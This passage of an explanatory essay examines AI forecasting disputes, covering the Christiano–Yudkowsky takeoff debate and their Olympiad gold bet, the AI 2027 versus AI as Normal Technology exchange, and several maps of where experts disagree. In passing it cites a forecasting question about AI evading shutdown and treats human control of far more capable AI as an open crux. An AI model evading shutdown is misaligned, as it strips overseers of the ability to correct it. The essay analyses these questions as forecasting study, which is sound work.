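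Christiano had made his view precise in 2018 by predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so people would notice. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can do something extraordinary, someone will build one that does nearly the same thing slightly less well, and companies will already be making money from it. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling in speed might take another six months and the one after that three.

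Yudkowsky replied that small improvements can have sudden effects. If each neutron in a nuclear pile sets off 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but haven't travelled even a tenth of the way to the moon. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select apes for usefulness, whereas companies try to make AI useful at every stage, so they should find valuable partial versions first.

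### Why they struggled to find a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky were both willing to bet, but they had trouble finding an event on which their predictions differed. Both tended to extend existing trends when predicting the next few years. Christiano mostly talked about revenue and investment, while Yudkowsky cared about what a new prototype could do. Slow economic growth would not count against Yudkowsky's view, because he thought regulation would keep even impressive AI from adding much to growth. His reason was that people could already design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it.

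Yudkowsky's view also ruled out very little in the near term. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's programming model Codex stagnated for five years, or if large numbers of programmers adopted it within two. Christiano objected that someone who says events keep surprising the other side should be able to name such an event in advance. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to publish his own predictions for the next five years, so that others could disagree with them.

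Christiano and Yudkowsky's predictions differed most clearly about events that would come too late for a useful bet. Christiano suggested betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10% in one year before AI ended the world, but he saw the problem for Yudkowsky: "you don't get to win until doom".

Past events didn't settle the disagreement either. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, a clear break in the trend. Christiano thought such a jump was unsurprising when a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, but he didn't expect one in a field where everyone was already spending heavily.

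Corporate spending on AI might have been a good subject for a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expected investment to reach trillions of dollars before the most dangerous systems arrived, making it hard for one team to leap ahead. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but hoped to find something that would resolve earlier. The largest technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone, according to a news report cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND. Christiano had also guessed that AI would bring in trillions in revenue, a much higher bar, but spending on this scale still fits his view better than Yudkowsky's.

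### The Olympiad bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano settled on the question of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Metaculus gave a similar challenge about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano started at 4%, then went through ten years of past exams and found that solving four of the six problems was enough for gold more often than he had thought. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he described as usually the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem.

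Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result both expected, no gold, would have been very weak evidence about whose view was better. Gold would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of two, but no gold would favor Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (92% against 84%). An onlooker who had trusted them equally would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after gold, or 52% for Christiano after no gold. Even these shifts may be too large, because neither man had thought about the question for long.

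Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, wrote down in advance how his views might change if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI very quickly becomes far more capable than people, might rise from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%. He would change these less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems.

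We can calculate from those figures how good a crux the bet was for Christiano. If gold had an 8% chance and would raise his estimate of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, then no gold had to lower it to 28.3% to keep his expected estimate at 30%. The value of information is about 0.0033, or 1.3% of the maximum, compared with 2.08% for Alice's question about AI evading shutdown. For him, gold was closer to a red flag than to a question he could expect to learn much from.

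In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-level results at the International Math Olympiad. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's experimental model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, with three former medalists grading each proof. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet, records some confusion about whether the deadline was the 2025 Olympiad or the end of that year, but Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve as yes.

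Yudkowsky's forecast had been closer on gold. But both systems failed the sixth problem, so Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem proved correct that year, though not the next. Progress had also surprised people in the field. The OpenAI researcher who announced the gold result had predicted in 2021 that AI would score only 30% on the MATH test by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

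AI's result on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was weak evidence about whether progress is abrupt. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the exam was unusually lopsided, with five easy or medium problems and one extremely hard one. AI could already solve problems as hard as the five, and in 2024 a specialized Google system had solved a harder one. The main advance was reliability, since the new models got five proofs right with a single submission each.

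The best AI systems solved four problems in 2024, five in 2025 and all six in 2026. This looks more like Christiano's steady improvement than a sudden jump, even though it came sooner than he expected. However, the systems and the difficulty of the exams differed from year to year.

Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so even a sudden success there wouldn't show that progress could be sudden in a crowded field. By his own rule, he should have raised his estimate of a hard takeoff by less than the full 20 points. He accepted the result, but that doesn't show whether he raised his estimate by less than that. When the market resolved, one commenter admitted losing track of what the original disagreement was about.

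### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Another pair of opponents first looked for points of agreement. In April 2025, the month the *AI 2027* scenario came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change the world more like electricity did, over decades, as people and organizations learned to use it.

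In November 2025 members of both groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that most existing tests would soon be too easy for it, though it might still fail at mundane tasks. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They wanted companies to be more open and governments to understand the industry better, and they thought it would be bad if AI research sped up dramatically in secret.

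Both groups expected AI to be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Both also thought that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when it will arrive. They could still disagree about how dangerous it would be, since a technology that isn't normal need not be catastrophic.

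Several other questions divide them:

- **Speed of adoption.** Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations, laws and habits limit how fast any technology spreads. The *AI 2027* scenario depends much less on this, because an AI company can use its own systems for research before anyone else adopts them.
- **Whether superintelligence is a coherent prospect.** Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could leave people far behind. People's abilities depend on their tools, and some tasks, such as predicting elections, may have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI keeps improving well past the best human researchers.
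- **Whether institutions can adapt.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, monitoring and limits on what AI may do to keep people in control. In *AI 2027*, competition pushes companies and governments to rely on systems they don't understand.

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with AI researcher Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. The three call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They want institutions to reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense.

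This is less of a retreat than it may sound, because *AI as Normal Technology* had already counted transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. But taking automated AI research seriously brings Narayanan and Kapoor closer to the question on which *AI 2027* depends.

### Which of these could be tested soon

The most promising question to test is whether AI speeds up AI research. Companies could publish how much of their research AI does, and outsiders could check whether progress accelerates as that share rises. Both measurements are necessary because, as Sarma and colleagues note, researchers might automate more work merely to keep progress at its present rate. The companies have the best data, and people's impressions are a poor substitute. In a METR experiment with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had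 made them 19% slower.

Adoption is easier to measure, but the measurements are harder to interpret. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while a study of Danish workers found minimal effects on the wider economy through early 2024. The small effects fit the view that institutions slow everything down, but electricity also took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Someone who expects rapid change can also argue that far more capable AI would solve its own adoption problems. The two sides would need to agree in advance on what to measure and by when, such as how many companies let AI make certain decisions without human approval by 2028.

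As a sharper test of superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple tools, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A tournament could test the forecasting claim within a year or two. If AI won by a wide margin, that would undermine one of their main reasons for doubting superintelligence. But this looks like a crux, in Sabien's terms, for their side only. If AI merely matched people, those who expect superintelligence would have little reason to change their minds, because an AI could be mediocre at predicting elections and excellent at AI research.

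Disagreements about institutions are the hardest to test. How institutions respond to a small accident is some evidence of how they would handle a large one, but Carlsmith and Soares drew different lessons from Chernobyl and COVID-19. A more useful test would be for both sides to name a kind of accident now and predict how governments would respond to it within a year.

### Three maps of the dispute

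*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, was an early attempt to map the arguments of many people at once. Its diagram links contested claims to the scenarios and research plans they support, and shows how much depends on a few questions, such as whether advanced AI will be a single agent with goals or a collection of services. But it mainly covers disputes among people already working on AI safety, and takes for granted some premises that outsiders reject. It gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell from it which disagreements matter most. It also predates the language models that now dominate the subject.

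Sarma and colleagues reviewed published forecasts and arguments and found three cruxes about AGI:

1. Capability: can companies reach AGI by giving existing methods more computing power and data, or do they need fundamentally new ideas?
2. Diffusion: how fast would AGI change the economy?
3. Takeoff: how fast would AI improve after matching people at key mental tasks?

For each crux, they suggest evidence that might settle it. For capability, the evidence is how well models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle truly unfamiliar problems. They put *AI 2027* among the "scaling maximalists", who expect existing methods to be enough. They cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the "economic skeptics", who may expect AGI soon but think its economic effects will be slow. Keeping these questions separate is useful because people often mistake a forecast of slow economic change for one of slow technical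 progress.

Language models drafted most of the report, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Kokotajlo and Narayanan both gave feedback, which makes it less likely that the report badly misstates either side. The bigger limitation is that all three cruxes are about when AGI will come and how fast things will change, and none is about whether people could control it. The two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study largely agreed about how capable AI would become this century, but still disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe. The label "economic skeptic" also leaves out much of what Narayanan and Kapoor believe, including their doubts about superintelligence.

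*Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong, uses language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The models sort the premises, including unstated ones, into five types. The paper then compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in 9,182 pairs, most of them from people who had never debated each other. In 82% of the pairs, the conclusions contradict each other. The paper uses the models to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain if the others were resolved.

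| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5.5% | about 4.1% |

Speakers talked a lot about present facts but disagreed about them much less than the number of premises about them would suggest. Much of their disagreement was about forecasts, which were a small part of what they said. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain one that went wrong.

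A method like this could overlook values, since speakers often leave them unstated. But the same method classed a third of disagreements about AI companions as being about values, so it can evidently find them. Rosenberg and colleagues also saw little sign of moral conflict, which makes the finding more credible.

The method has other weaknesses. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and these guests often talk about science and technology. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check the later step of deciding where two arguments conflict. A root disagreement is also not necessarily a crux. LeCun might learn that AI will improve suddenly and still be an optimist for some other reason. The models can identify a contradiction between two statements, but finding out what would change LeCun's mind requires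 asking him.

### Whether weaker AI is a guide to stronger AI

The question of how much people can learn about very powerful AI from earlier systems comes up throughout these debates and maps. Christiano expects powerful AI to have weaker predecessors that do nearly the same things, and Yudkowsky doesn't. People who expect slow adoption point to earlier technologies, and their opponents reply that no earlier technology could help install itself. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed new technical threats, and Yampolskiy replies that extinction would leave no second chance.

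Evidence settles little in these debates partly because both sides can fit it to their expectations. Someone who expects a sharp break can say that today's systems come before it, so evidence from them may not apply afterward. Someone who expects continuity can treat each new ability as another step in a gradual process. Both responses may be sincere, and either may be right. The table shows how far each main crux can be tested before the outcome it is meant to predict occurs.

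| Crux | Can anyone find out beforehand? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI win Olympiad gold by 2025? | Yes | It did, but missed the hardest problem |
| Are existing methods enough for AGI? | Partly, from results on unfamiliar problems | Strong results in mathematics, less clear on open-ended tasks |
| Will AI greatly speed up AI research? | Yes, if companies share their data | Open |
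| Will the economy adopt AI quickly? | Partly, but slow early effects fit both views | Open |
| Can AI far outperform people who have good tools? | Partly, from forecasting contests | Open |
| Will institutions respond in time? | Only from smaller accidents | Open |
| Can people control AI far more capable than themselves? | No, only from weaker systems | Open |

The questions near the top are the easiest to answer, but they are the least informative about catastrophe. The last one matters most to many people and is the hardest to test. The question about AI research is a useful middle case, because a large speed-up in research would be visible before superintelligence existed and would directly affect how much time people have to prepare.

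So far, no resolved crux has clearly led anyone in these debates to change sides. Sarma and colleagues mention the idea that existing systems can't make the creative leaps needed to invent better ones. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are evidence against this idea, but they are not conclusive, because people contributed key ideas to both proofs. Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts of when AI will match top experts, but both still expect it to happen.

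Christiano came closest to a proper test because he put numbers on how he expected to change his mind. He could complete it by publishing his current estimate of the probability of a hard takeoff and explaining how much of any change was due to the Olympiad.
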